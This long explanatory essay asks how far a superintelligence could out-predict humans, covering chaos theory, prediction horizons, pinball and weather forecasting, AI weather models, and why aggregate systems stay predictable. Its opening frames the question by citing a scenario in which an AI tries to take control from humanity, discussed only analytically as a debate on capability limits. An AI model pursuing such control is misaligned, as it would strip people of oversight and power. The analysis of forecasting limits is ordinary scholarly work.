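# Is the world too complex to predict, or are important parts of it simple enough to exploit?

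## What is the disagreement about?

Writers on the future of artificial intelligence often discuss superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The disagreement is about how much better than people such a system could foresee and shape events. If someone asked it to predict an election three years away, or to steer a company through the next decade, it might see the outcome coming while human experts were still guessing. Or it might have to guess too, and do only slightly better than the experts, because the outcome depends on many small things that nobody can know in time.

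The answer affects how dangerous such a system could be. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, applies the question to a scenario in which a machine tries to take control from humanity. People might not be at much of a disadvantage if they are already close to the best possible level at the skills that decide such a contest, but they would be in serious trouble if they are far below it.

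### Laplace's demon

The standard picture of perfect prediction comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In his *Essay on probabilities* (1814), he imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at a single instant, and could do the calculations. For this being, later named Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain", and the past and the future would be equally plain.

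Laplace thought people had come closest to the demon's knowledge in astronomy, but he did not expect them to match it. Alexis Clairaut had calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would disturb Halley's comet, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the start of April 1759. The comet arrived within a month of that date. Laplace wrote that a molecule of air follows laws just as strict as a comet does, and that only human ignorance makes the two look different. He saw probability as the tool for reasoning under that ignorance. The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) that this point about ignorance and probability was Laplace's real one, and that the demon was a straw man.

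Lawrence divides the demon's power into laws, data and computation. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, make the same division more precisely. The demon knows the true rule by which a system's state changes and the exact starting state, and it can calculate any later state as fast as it likes. Even if the universe contains genuine chance, the demon can still give perfectly accurate probabilities, though it can't say which outcome will occur.

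### Four barriers to prediction

Any real reasoner falls short of the demon, and people tend to attribute this to the world's "complexity". They use that word for at least four different obstacles, and greater intelligence helps far more with some than with others.

One reason the world may be hard to predict is that errors grow. When billiard balls collide, a small error in aim becomes a larger error in direction, and each further collision enlarges it. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence could not find out, uses tenfold growth per collision as a rough figure. At that rate, an aim accurate to one part in a million is useless after six collisions, and making it ten times more accurate adds only one more. Gizmodo's *The Physical Limit of Trick Shots in Billiards* reports that even on an ideal table, the gravity of the people walking around it affects where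 the balls go after six or seven collisions. A system like this is called chaotic because tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, even though it follows fixed rules. Greater intelligence could extend the forecast somewhat by designing better instruments, but each equal extension requires multiplying the precision by the same factor again.

Missing facts are a different problem from chaos. If the last owner of a used car kept no service records, the buyer lacks the facts that would show whether the engine will last the year, even if nothing about the engine is chaotic. A good mechanic can tell more than the buyer from the wear on the tyres and the sound of the engine, and a better reasoner could tell still more, or would know which part to open up. So intelligence can help a great deal if some trace of the missing facts survives, but no reasoner can recover information that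 the world no longer contains.

Sometimes we know all the facts and rules, but the calculation takes too long. Suppose a courier with twenty parcels wants the shortest route and knows every distance. Twenty stops can come in about 2.4 billion billion orders, and a computer that checked a billion orders a second would need 77 years. A method from the early 1960s builds the shortest route from the shortest partial routes and needs only about 400 million steps, which take less than a second at a billion steps a second. Each extra stop still roughly doubles the work, though, and some processes seem to have no shortcut. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility, meaning that the quickest way to learn the result is to run the process. There is also no general procedure for telling which processes have shortcuts. A superintelligence would find more shortcuts than people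 have, but, as *The Structure of Opacity* points out, it would often learn that a process has none only by searching for one and failing.

The last obstacle applies only to forecasts about people, who may change their behaviour in response. If a navigation app shows every driver that a side road is empty, so many may take it that it fills within minutes. An intelligent forecaster can partly overcome this by allowing for the reaction or keeping the forecast private. Intelligence helps less when the people reacting are also clever and are looking for the same patterns. AI Impacts suggests that this is the better way to think about financial markets, where traders have a reason to find any pattern and act on it.

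These four obstacles leave out one of the demon's powers, knowledge of the true laws. Not knowing the laws can harm a prediction as much as the other obstacles do. Frigg and colleagues simulated a fish population with two nearly identical rules, and within eight simulated weeks the probabilities from the two rules no longer overlapped at all. But better theories are among the things that more intelligence is most likely to produce. In practice the obstacles occur together. An election forecast, for example, suffers from unmeasured opinions, from campaigns that read the polls and react to them, and perhaps from a storm on polling day.

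### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of striking the Earth in 2032. Further measurements then settled whether it would. Uncertainty like this is reducible, meaning that more data, computation or better reasoning would remove it. Uncertainty is irreducible if no obtainable data or reasoning would remove it. A billiard shot involves both kinds. A better camera reduces the error in the measured starting position, but thermal noise and quantum effects limit how accurately anyone can predict the shot.

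The asteroid example comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by Knight Columbia, is one of the main texts in the dispute. They contrast it with a 10 percent chance of nuclear war in the next decade, a number they think further observation is unlikely to settle. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, questions whether the contrast is so sharp. It argues that a being with complete foreknowledge would put both risks at either 0 or 100 percent. It also cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. Forecasters with access to the same public facts who disagree this much cannot all be at the limit of what anyone could know, so at least part of the uncertainty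 about nuclear war must be reducible. How large a part is much harder to say, because it depends on what counts as "obtainable" in the definition, and a spy could learn facts that a pollster could not.

A forecaster can be right often without having any skill. Someone in a desert town who predicts every morning that it will not rain will nearly always be right. Meteorologists therefore judge a forecast against a simple baseline, such as the historical average for that place and date. According to Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, detailed weather simulations do worse than historical averages beyond about ten days.

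### Three games

The skill ceiling of a task is the best performance any agent could reach, however intelligent. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling. Headroom can be small because the task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or because it is so hard that no agent could do it well. AI Impacts uses three games to show the difference.

Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw in tic-tac-toe, and a superintelligence could do no better against a competent opponent.

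Chess has a great deal of headroom above human play. The best program has been stronger than the best human since 1997. Narayanan and Kapoor think such gaps are rare in real-world tasks, but they accept that a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. Nobody knows how much better than today's programs it is possible to play, because a table with the true value of every position, though possible in principle, would be astronomically large. Before programs overtook humans, nobody could have measured the headroom at all, because the strongest grandmasters had only other humans to compare themselves with, and the record of their games did not show how much better play could get. The same difficulty affects every field in which humans are still the best performers.

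*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates that no intelligence could predict a pinball's path for more than about a dozen bounces, because bouncing among round bumpers magnifies small errors so quickly. A superintelligence with more precise cameras might beat a person at predicting where the ball will be after eight. Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps that return it to them, so it spends little time among the bumpers. A low limit on predicting the ball therefore doesn't have to mean a low limit on scoring points.

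### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for forecasts of real events is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain tomorrow and a 30 percent chance of a rail strike next week. It rains, and there is no strike. The forecasts were off by 0.2 and 0.3, and the Brier score is the average of the squares of those errors, 0.04 and 0.09, which is 0.065. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50 percent to both questions would have scored 0.25. If the strike had gone ahead, the error on that question would have been 0.7 and the forecaster's score would have been 0.265, slightly worse than answering 50 percent to both.

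A little algebra connects the score to the two kinds of uncertainty. Let p be the probability that the best obtainable information would support, and let q be the probability that the forecaster actually gives. The event happens with probability p, so the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This rearranges to

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is irreducible, even for a perfect reasoner. The term (q − p)² comes from imperfect reasoning and is zero when q equals p. If p is 0.7 and the forecaster says 0.5, the expected score is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, and a superintelligence could remove only the 0.04. It couldn't improve on a forecast of 50 percent for a fair coin, because that is already the right answer.

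Nobody can observe p, so a forecaster's record shows only the sum of the two parts. A team of excellent human forecasters with an average score of, say, 0.15 might be close to the best possible score or well short of it. If a rival scores better on the same questions, the team had room to improve.

### The two camps

The disagreement is about how much better than humans a superintelligence could be at the tasks that would give it power over events. Nobody in the debate believes it could predict everything, as Laplace's demon could.

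One camp holds that many of these tasks have a low ceiling on performance and that the best humans are already near it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Heninger and Johnson agree only in part. They hold that some abilities have provably low ceilings, but grant that many others leave ample room to outperform humans. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman add that the advantage of greater intelligence shrinks as goals become more distant in time.

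The other camp accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why human ability should already have reached that limit. The AI Futures Project holds this position. Kaj Sotala reached a similar view in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, which concludes that the limits to prediction are real but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, and might even master domains that are now too hard for people. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a short essay on the same side, argues that the answer depends on whether humanity has already found most of the predictable structure in the world or only the part that was easiest to find.

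## How far ahead can a chaotic system be predicted?

How much predictable structure people have overlooked has to be worked out field by field. For chaotic systems, though, a short formula gives how far ahead any forecaster, however intelligent, could predict, given how accurately they can measure the present.

### The horizon formula

One simple chaotic system starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops the 1 in front of the decimal point if there is one, and repeats these steps on each result. Starting from 0.3127, the first three results are 0.6254, 0.2508 and 0.5016. Starting from 0.3128 gives nearly the same results, 0.6256, 0.2512 and 0.5024. By the eleventh step, however, the first sequence has reached 0.4096 and the second 0.6144. The gap began at 0.0001 and doubled at every step, even though the rule involves no randomness.

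Small errors in any chaotic system grow in this way. If the starting error is d, the error after a time t is about

d × e^(λt).

The Lyapunov exponent, λ (the Greek letter lambda), is the average rate at which small errors grow. When λ is negative, errors shrink, as they do for a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. A chaotic system has a positive λ. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. In the doubling game, λ is 0.69 per step, so the Lyapunov time is about 1.4 steps.

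A forecast is worth having until its error reaches some tolerance a, such as the error of a simple baseline. Setting d × e^(λt) equal to a and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

(1/λ) × ln(a/d).

Because of the logarithm, better measurement extends the horizon very little. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a starting error of 0.0001, the horizon in the doubling game is about 10 steps. Each tenfold improvement in measurement adds about 3.3 steps, so measuring ten times better raises the horizon to 13.3 steps, and measuring a hundred times better raises it to 16.6.

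A more intelligent forecaster can reduce d by building better instruments or by extracting more information from the same data. But λ is a property of the system, so someone who only observes the system can't change it. The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the rule exactly, which nobody does for the weather. However, λ is an average. Errors grow slowly in some states and quickly in others, so a forecaster who can recognise the slow states can predict further ahead from them.

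### The pinball calculation

AI Impacts applies this reasoning to pinball. Its simplified board is flat and frictionless, with three round discs at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two discs is 5 cm. The ball moves at constant speed, losing no energy when it bounces. The forecaster knows the ball's velocity exactly but has its position slightly wrong. A real machine, with its slope and powered bumpers, would be harder to predict.

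Suppose the ball is heading for a point a little to one side of a disc's centre. It meets the curved surface at some angle θ and bounces off at the same angle on the other side, so its direction turns by 2θ. Now shift the path sideways by a tiny error d. Because the surface is curved, the shifted path meets it at an angle that differs by at least d/R, and the outgoing direction differs by at least twice that. Over the 5 cm to the next disc, the two paths therefore move apart by at least

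(2L/R) × d = 5d.

So every bounce multiplies the error by at least five. After 12 bounces, an error of 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, grows by a factor of at least 5^12, or about 244 million, and reaches at least 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disc, so the real ball may miss a disc that the predicted path hits in the middle.

Better equipment helps at first. A prediction based on a camera that located the ball to within a hundredth of a millimetre would fail after about five bounces. Measuring 100,000 times more precisely, to the width of an atom, would add about seven more. A further 1,000-fold improvement would add only ln(1,000)/ln(5), or about 4.3 bounces.

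AI Impacts treats atomic precision as a final limit because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the rule in quantum mechanics that an object with a more sharply defined position has a less sharply defined velocity. That seems too strict for such a heavy object. For a steel ball of 80 grams moving at a metre per second, the principle alone would allow a starting error as small as roughly 10^-17 metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. Atomic precision is still a generous assumption in practice, because the atoms on the surfaces of the ball and the discs jiggle with heat. The correction also changes little, since ten million times more precision adds only about ten bounces. At around 22 bounces, quantum uncertainty would have grown to the size of a disc, and even a full quantum calculation would give only probabilities of finding the ball in many different places.

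The calculation applies to a ball that nobody touches after the launch, and steering a ball is a different problem.

### Weather and climate

The modern study of chaos began with research on weather forecasting. Around 1960, most meteorologists forecast by treating tomorrow's weather as a weighted sum of features of today's. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to compare this method with a simulation of the moving air. According to Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty*, he used a computer about a million times slower than a laptop and looked for a simulated atmosphere whose weather never repeated.

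Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, proved that a system that stays within bounds but doesn't repeat itself must be unstable. Any system that stays within bounds, as winds and temperatures do, must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would follow its earlier course almost exactly from then on. Weather doesn't repeat itself like that, so small differences can't stay small. Lorenz also studied three equations for a layer of fluid heated from below and found that every solution was unstable. Since nobody can observe the atmosphere without some error, he concluded that an acceptable forecast for the distant future may well be impossible.

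In 1963 Lorenz thought the limit of prediction might be a few days or a few centuries away, according to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*. Lorenz (1975) later explained that the theory guarantees that predictability decays but doesn't give the rate, and that the first estimates came from very simple computer models.

Much remains predictable beyond the horizon. In the doubling game, nearly every starting number leads to a sequence that spends equal time in equal-sized parts of the range. A forecaster who has lost track of the sequence can still say that the millionth number has a 30 percent chance of being below 0.3, and that a long run of numbers will average one half. Lorenz noted that turbulent fluids also have irregular details but often orderly statistics.

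Climate can be predicted much further ahead than weather. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day three years from now, but a July day there will probably be warmer than a January day, and past records give fair odds of rain. A day's weather depends on the exact state of the air some days before, and small errors in measuring that state soon spoil the forecast. Climate depends on things that change slowly or regularly, such as the angle of the sun, the heat stored in the oceans and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Scientists can use these to predict that a century will be warmer.

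Long-run averages aren't always reliable, though. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems the odds drift unpredictably, which makes past records a poor guide. Other systems can settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start, so a forecaster who can't measure the starting state well enough won't know which pattern to expect. Some regularities may survive even then, such as the way a fluid's energy divides between large and small swirls. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find regularities like this that people have missed, but couldn't recover the details that chaos has made unpredictable.

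Weather services also forecast the odds for the coming days. They run the same model many times from slightly different starting states, and call the set of runs an ensemble. If it rains on Saturday in 35 of 50 runs, the chance of rain is about 70 percent. The runs drift apart as the forecast goes further ahead, until they look like a random selection of past weather for that time of year. By then the ensemble only reproduces the historical average, which could be calculated from past records with much less computing.

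### A limit that no measurement could extend

Under the horizon formula, each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same amount of time, so a forecaster with unlimited precision could predict as far ahead as they liked. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that some fluids have a limit that better measurement cannot extend. Within a fixed time, two nearly identical states of such a fluid become as different as two states picked at random, however small the initial difference. Although the fluid follows fixed rules, an observer could not distinguish it from one governed by chance.

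He starts from the fact that air moves on many scales at once. A gust lasts for seconds, a thunderstorm for hours and a large weather system for days. Errors in the small motions grow fastest, and they spread to larger ones. A forecaster who is wrong about the gusts will soon be wrong about the cloud, then the storm, and eventually the whole weather system.

ECMWF (2017), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, sets out a short version of the mathematics in its lecture slides. Let T be the time an error takes to spread into the largest swirls from swirls half their size. The equivalent time for smaller swirls depends on how the fluid's energy divides between scales. If the energy falls off as k^-p, where k is the number of waves that fit into a given distance, then each halving in size multiplies the time by 2^((p−3)/2). In ordinary turbulence p is 5/3, and the factor is 0.63.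 The total time for an error to climb from infinitely small swirls to the largest is then

T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = 2.7T.

Suppose, for illustration, that T is five days. The next three steps down take 3.1, 2.0 and 1.2 days, so the top four take about 11.4 days. The infinitely many smaller steps add only another 2.1 days. A forecaster who already knew every swirl down to a sixteenth of the largest size could therefore gain at most 2.1 days by measuring everything smaller perfectly. If p is 3 or more, the steps don't get shorter, so the sum is infinite and better measurement always extends the forecast. Aircraft measurements show that in the real atmosphere p is near 3 for large weather patterns and near 5/3 for motions smaller than a few hundred kilometres.

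Researchers in this field often use "butterfly effect" to mean this finite limit specifically, while in popular usage the phrase means any small cause having a large effect.

Lorenz's 1969 model has had its critics. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* gives the main objection, which is that Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow while emphasising results for the 5/3 energy pattern. Others have complained that the model leaves out friction and the process by which large storms draw their energy from temperature differences. The famous two-week limit doesn't even come from this model. It goes back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early global simulation doubled every five days. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, review this history along with several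 later estimates:

| How researchers made the estimate | Limit |
|---|---|
| Early global model with errors doubling every five days (1966) | about 2 weeks |
| Averages of many forecasts (2015) | about 23 days |
| Simulations detailed enough to show storm clouds, with nearly identical starts (2018–2020) | 17 days in the mid-latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| Modern forecast model with a tenth of today's starting error (2019) | about 15 days in the mid-latitudes |

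The rows don't all measure the same thing, since an average of many forecasts stays accurate longer than any single forecast. But none of the estimates goes far beyond three weeks.

Today's forecasts probably fail because of large-scale errors in their starting conditions rather than the growth of tiny disturbances. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths. They concluded that errors in the large-scale pattern may often limit such forecasts, even if no errors spread up from the smallest scales. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, report that the fast growth of small-scale errors would usually dominate only if forecasters cut today's starting errors to between 10 and 20 percent of their present size. Until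 then, the simple horizon formula is a fair guide, and each improvement in measurement still adds about as much forecast time as the last.

### The forecasting record

Weather services have scored their own forecasts for decades, so weather is the best place to test the theory. The usual score measures how closely the forecast's departures from the historical average match the actual departures. Forecasters generally calculate it for the air pressure pattern about five and a half kilometres up, which shows the large areas of high and low pressure. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 means no relation, and by convention a forecast is useful at 0.6 or above.

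The same score shows why detailed simulations become less accurate than the historical average after about ten days. Let V be the average squared departure of the weather from its historical average. Predicting that average every day gives a mean squared error of V. A simulation whose weather is realistic but unrelated to the real weather has an error of 2V, because its own departures add to the real ones. More generally, a realistic forecast has an error of 2V(1 − r), where r is that score, so it is less accurate than the historical average once r drops below 0.5. An ensemble average does better because averaging cancels out the differences between runs, leaving a forecast that moves smoothly towards the historical average.

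Forecasters' rule of thumb is that the useful range of weather forecasts grows by about a day per decade, so a six-day forecast is now roughly as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. The improvement came from better models and better estimates of the starting state, which depend on satellites and on methods for combining millions of observations. Heninger and Johnson remark that progress looks linear, and guess that this is because exponentially more computing power went into a problem that was getting exponentially harder. The horizon formula is consistent with their guess, because large-scale errors double in about a day, so halving the starting error every ten years would add one day per decade.

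Since about 2022, forecasters have had neural networks as well as physics simulations. Each network learns from about 40 years of reconstructed global weather to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 or 24 hours ahead from its current state. Feeding the output back in produces longer forecasts. Well-known examples are Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, and the more recent Aurora and GenCast, the last of which produces ensembles. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models beat the best physics simulations on a wide range of common scores, and that leading weather centres are putting them into daily use.

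The saving in computing time is much larger than the gain in accuracy. In their 2023 tests, Selz and Craig ran five three-day forecasts with Pangu-Weather and five with ICON, a physics model developed by the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. Pangu-Weather needed 16 core hours, meaning hours of work by one processor core. ICON needed 2,900 at a similar level of detail, and 1.3 million with enough detail to show individual storm clouds. After three days, the errors in the high-altitude wind were all between 4.6 and 4.9 metres per second, with Pangu-Weather's very slightly smaller.

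These models also showed that it is possible to forecast well by learning from past weather alone, which Lorenz and others had doubted. One estimate put the necessary record at about 10^30 years, because it assumed that a forecaster would search the archive for a past day that closely matched today across a large part of the globe, and almost no such matches exist. A neural network doesn't need a close match, because it fits a smooth rule to all its examples together and can apply what it learns about storms in one region to another. The estimate was therefore correct for one method but didn't set a limit on predicting the atmosphere. Other claims that prediction is impossible may also depend on an unstated assumption about the method.

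The networks tend to miss extremes beyond anything in their training data, and physics models still do better on record-breaking events. The networks also haven't extended the forecast horizon very far. Hassanzadeh and colleagues measured a useful range of 9.3 days for Pangu-Weather and 9.1 days for a similar network they trained themselves. Ensemble averages keep some skill until about day 23. Beyond that, every method in everyday use does no better than the baseline, except for what forecasters can learn from slow influences such as ocean temperatures.

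### Is the butterfly effect missing from AI models?

Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one gust changed, so evidence about the ultimate limit of prediction has to come from models. Researchers run "twin" forecasts that start almost identically and measure how quickly they separate. If AI models are as accurate as physics models, we might expect both to give the same estimate of the limit.

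Selz and Craig's 2023 experiment compared how small differences in the starting state grow in Pangu-Weather, an AI model, and ICON, a physics-based one. The forecasts started from the weather of 26 June 2021, when there were strong thunderstorms over North America. The starting differences were either as large as the estimated uncertainty in the starting state or a thousand times smaller. With the larger differences, the two models behaved similarly. With the smaller ones, the ICON forecasts separated extremely fast in the first hours, while the Pangu-Weather forecasts separated at their usual slow rate. After three days, the energy in the wind differences was about 100,000 times smaller in Pangu-Weather than in ICON. Taken at face value, the AI model's results would mean that forecasters could extend the prediction horizon without limit by measuring the starting state more accurately.

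Selz and Craig widened the test in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). They compared six AI models with very different designs against ICON on six signs of the butterfly effect, such as whether early errors grow in places where it is raining. No AI model showed all six in a physically consistent way. Some showed no sudden early error growth. Others did, and seemed to have a prediction limit of 15 to 17 days, but the cause turned out to be rounding errors on the graphics chips that ran them. For two of these models, the effect vanished when the researchers used ordinary processors instead.

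ICON did show a limit, at 12 to 13 days. The horizon lengthened steadily as the starting errors shrank to about a tenth of their present size, in line with the simple formula. Further reductions helped less and less, until the horizon stopped lengthening. The limit depends on how much error a user will accept. Selz and Craig counted a forecast as lost when the differences between runs reached a quarter of their maximum.

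Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data. Weather archives record the atmosphere on a coarse grid at intervals of an hour or more, which leaves out the small, fast motions where errors grow quickest. They tested this explanation on a toy system with 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. A network trained on all the variables at very short intervals reproduced the explosive growth of tiny errors. A network of the same design that saw only the slow variables at longer intervals failed to reproduce this growth, but it forecast the slow variables much better, with errors about seven times smaller.

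They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks with different time steps. The 24-hour network is useful for 9.3 days, but the 1-hour network is useful for only 2.0 days and showed something like the butterfly effect. The number of steps can't fully explain this gap. The 1-hour network feeds its own output back in 24 times as often, which gives errors more chances to build up, but in the toy system, networks given only the slow variables kept their slow error growth even at the shortest time step.

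The AI models seem to learn the average effect of the small motions on the large ones without following the small motions themselves. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards, and one reconstructed the past usefully for 6.5 days. This should be nearly impossible, because friction wipes out small differences as time runs forward, and those differences grow explosively in reverse. The result suggests that the coarse version of the atmosphere the network learned is much calmer than the real one.

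These results explain why an AI model can forecast well but be unreliable for estimating how far ahead prediction is ultimately possible. A model without small motions can't show how much they degrade a forecast. Selz and Craig conclude that the physics models are more trustworthy on this question. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are more cautious, because physics models also have known faults and an AI model that disagrees with one isn't necessarily wrong.

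### Forecasts tuned in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tried to test the limit against the real atmosphere by asking whether any starting state would have let GraphCast forecast correctly for much longer than two weeks. For 732 starting times, two on each day of 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather over the following 14 days, and adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this hundreds of times for each case. The method requires data on the weather being forecast, so it can't be used to predict future weather.

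Ten days ahead, the adjusted forecasts had on average 86 percent less error than the originals, and the smallest reduction was 77 percent. For 61 of the starting times, the researchers extended the adjustment to 32 days. Those forecasts stayed above the usual threshold of usefulness for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill until day 33. The changes to the starting state were about as large as the errors analysts normally make in estimating it. On average, they strengthened the tropical air circulation in the starting state, which other researchers think the weather archive understates.

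Vonich and Hakim argued that the atmosphere's large patterns must therefore be predictable at least 30 days ahead, and that small-scale errors may affect these patterns only weakly.

Ordinary chaos would not rule out such a result. In the doubling game, someone who later learns whether each of the next 30 numbers fell above or below one half can work out the starting number to nine decimal places, perhaps far more accurately than they could have measured it. The result challenges only Lorenz's stricter claim, made in 1969, that small motions ruin every forecast within about two weeks. If he was right, no starting state on GraphCast's coarse grid should produce a forecast that stays close to the real weather for a month, because motions too small for the grid would push the two apart.

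But the adjustments may have achieved this good fit by compensating for GraphCast's faults as well as for errors in the starting state. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather. If the adjustments had only made the starting states more accurate, both models should have improved about equally. At day four, when Pangu-Weather improved most, its error fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. Some of this gap arose because Pangu-Weather can't use all the information in the adjusted states, but much of the improvement was evidently specific to GraphCast.

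A later experiment by the same researchers, Vonich and Hakim (2026), weakened their case further. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, they left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast instead, separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. By tuning about 90,000 numbers, a quarter of one percent of the model's size, they cut the error at day ten by 86 percent, about as much as they had by changing the starting state. So we can't tell from a very good fit in hindsight whether the original error came from the starting state or the model.

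They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. Under this rule, the new starting states reduced GraphCast's error over the ten days by 31 percent, compared with 79 percent without the rule. Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14 to 21 percent. The results under this rule seem to give a fairer estimate of how much of the gain came from better starting states, although the two models may share some faults because they learned from the same archive. When the researchers allowed a new correction to GraphCast for each day of the forecast, the fit improved further, but the risk of fitting accidents of those particular ten days also grew. They now say this makes them less sure that the 30-day forecasts show a longer natural limit.

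The evidence for a limit of around two to three weeks is therefore stronger than the evidence against it, though it comes from simulations that nobody can check directly. Either way, a superintelligence could improve somewhat on today's forecasts. Simulations suggest that cutting the starting error tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the mid-latitudes to about 15 days, and better instruments and better use of existing data could both help reduce that error. Reaching 30 days would be much harder, even if Lorenz was wrong about a finite limit. If errors double every day, extending the horizon from 10 days to 30 requires making the starting error 2^20, or about a million, times smaller.

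## Why are some complicated systems simple to predict?

The air in a sealed bottle is far more chaotic than the weather. *The Structure of Opacity* describes a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry, which found that the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would make the paths of gas molecules unpredictable after about fifty collisions. An air molecule collides that many times in roughly a hundred-millionth of a second. Yet anyone can predict the pressure in the bottle from its temperature, today or next year.

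A system whose parts behave chaotically can therefore still be predictable as a whole. Whether it is depends on what the forecaster wants to know, and on whether answering that takes a few facts or all of them.

### Where simplicity comes from

Four litres of air at room temperature contain about 10^23 molecules. A complete description would need six numbers for each one, three for its position and three for its velocity. Coarse-graining means describing a system by a few summary quantities instead of all its parts, and for a gas this works extremely well:

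PV = NkT.

Here P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature above absolute zero and k a constant. If the bottle warms from 20°C to 50°C (293 to 323 degrees above absolute zero), the pressure rises by a factor of 323/293, or about 10 percent. The pressure comes from an enormous number of tiny impacts on the walls, and their irregularities almost cancel, leaving a fluctuation of about 1/√N, or three parts in a trillion.

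The irregularities cancel only if the parts vary more or less independently. Suppose each of N parts varies with standard deviation σ, and any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

If one household's spending has a standard deviation of σ, the average across a million independent households has a standard deviation of only a thousandth of σ. If the correlation between households is just 0.01, that rises a hundredfold to a tenth of σ, and adding more households hardly reduces it. People copy each other and react to the same news, which is one reason crowds are harder to predict than gases.

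Conservation laws also let a forecaster ignore details. Suppose a 20-tonne railway wagon rolling at 3 metres per second hits a stationary 40-tonne wagon and couples to it. The metal bends and heats up in ways that nobody could calculate atom by atom. But the total momentum stays the same, so the 60 tonnes must move off together at 1 metre per second. The mathematician Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that conservation laws like this follow from symmetries. Momentum is conserved because the laws of motion are the same everywhere.

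Other systems are simple to predict because their fast processes finish before the slow ones have progressed much. When someone stirs a cup of coffee, the swirls die out within about a minute, but the coffee takes much longer to cool. To predict its temperature, we can ignore the swirls and assume the coffee loses heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room. If coffee at 80°C in a 20°C room reaches 50°C after twenty minutes, it will be at about 35°C after forty. The atmosphere has no such gap between fast and slow processes, which is why errors in its small motions can spread to the large ones.

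Some systems are also simple to predict because their starting state matters less over time. Suppose a stream brings 12 million litres of water into a lake every day, and a tenth of the lake's water flows out every day. The lake will settle at 120 million litres, where the outflow equals the inflow. Whether it starts empty or with twice that volume, it will be within half a percent of that level after 60 days. Near a stable equilibrium like this, even large errors shrink, so a forecaster barely needs to measure the starting state.

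### Sloppy models

Several of these mechanisms operate together when a drop of dye spreads through still water. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, studied a simplified version in which particles hop at random along a line. At each step a particle stays where it is or moves up to three places left or right, so the model has seven adjustable probabilities. All seven matter equally after one step, but after many steps the distribution of the particles depends almost entirely on three combinations of them: how fast particles appear or vanish, how fast they drift, and how fast they spread out. If particles can't appear or vanish, and left and right are equivalent, only the rate of spreading remains.

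For example, suppose that at each step some particles move one place left or right, while others stay put three-quarters of the time and otherwise jump two places in either direction. The two kinds look different after one step. After 100 steps, about 73 percent of each kind will be within ten places of the start, and telling them apart would take a great many observations.

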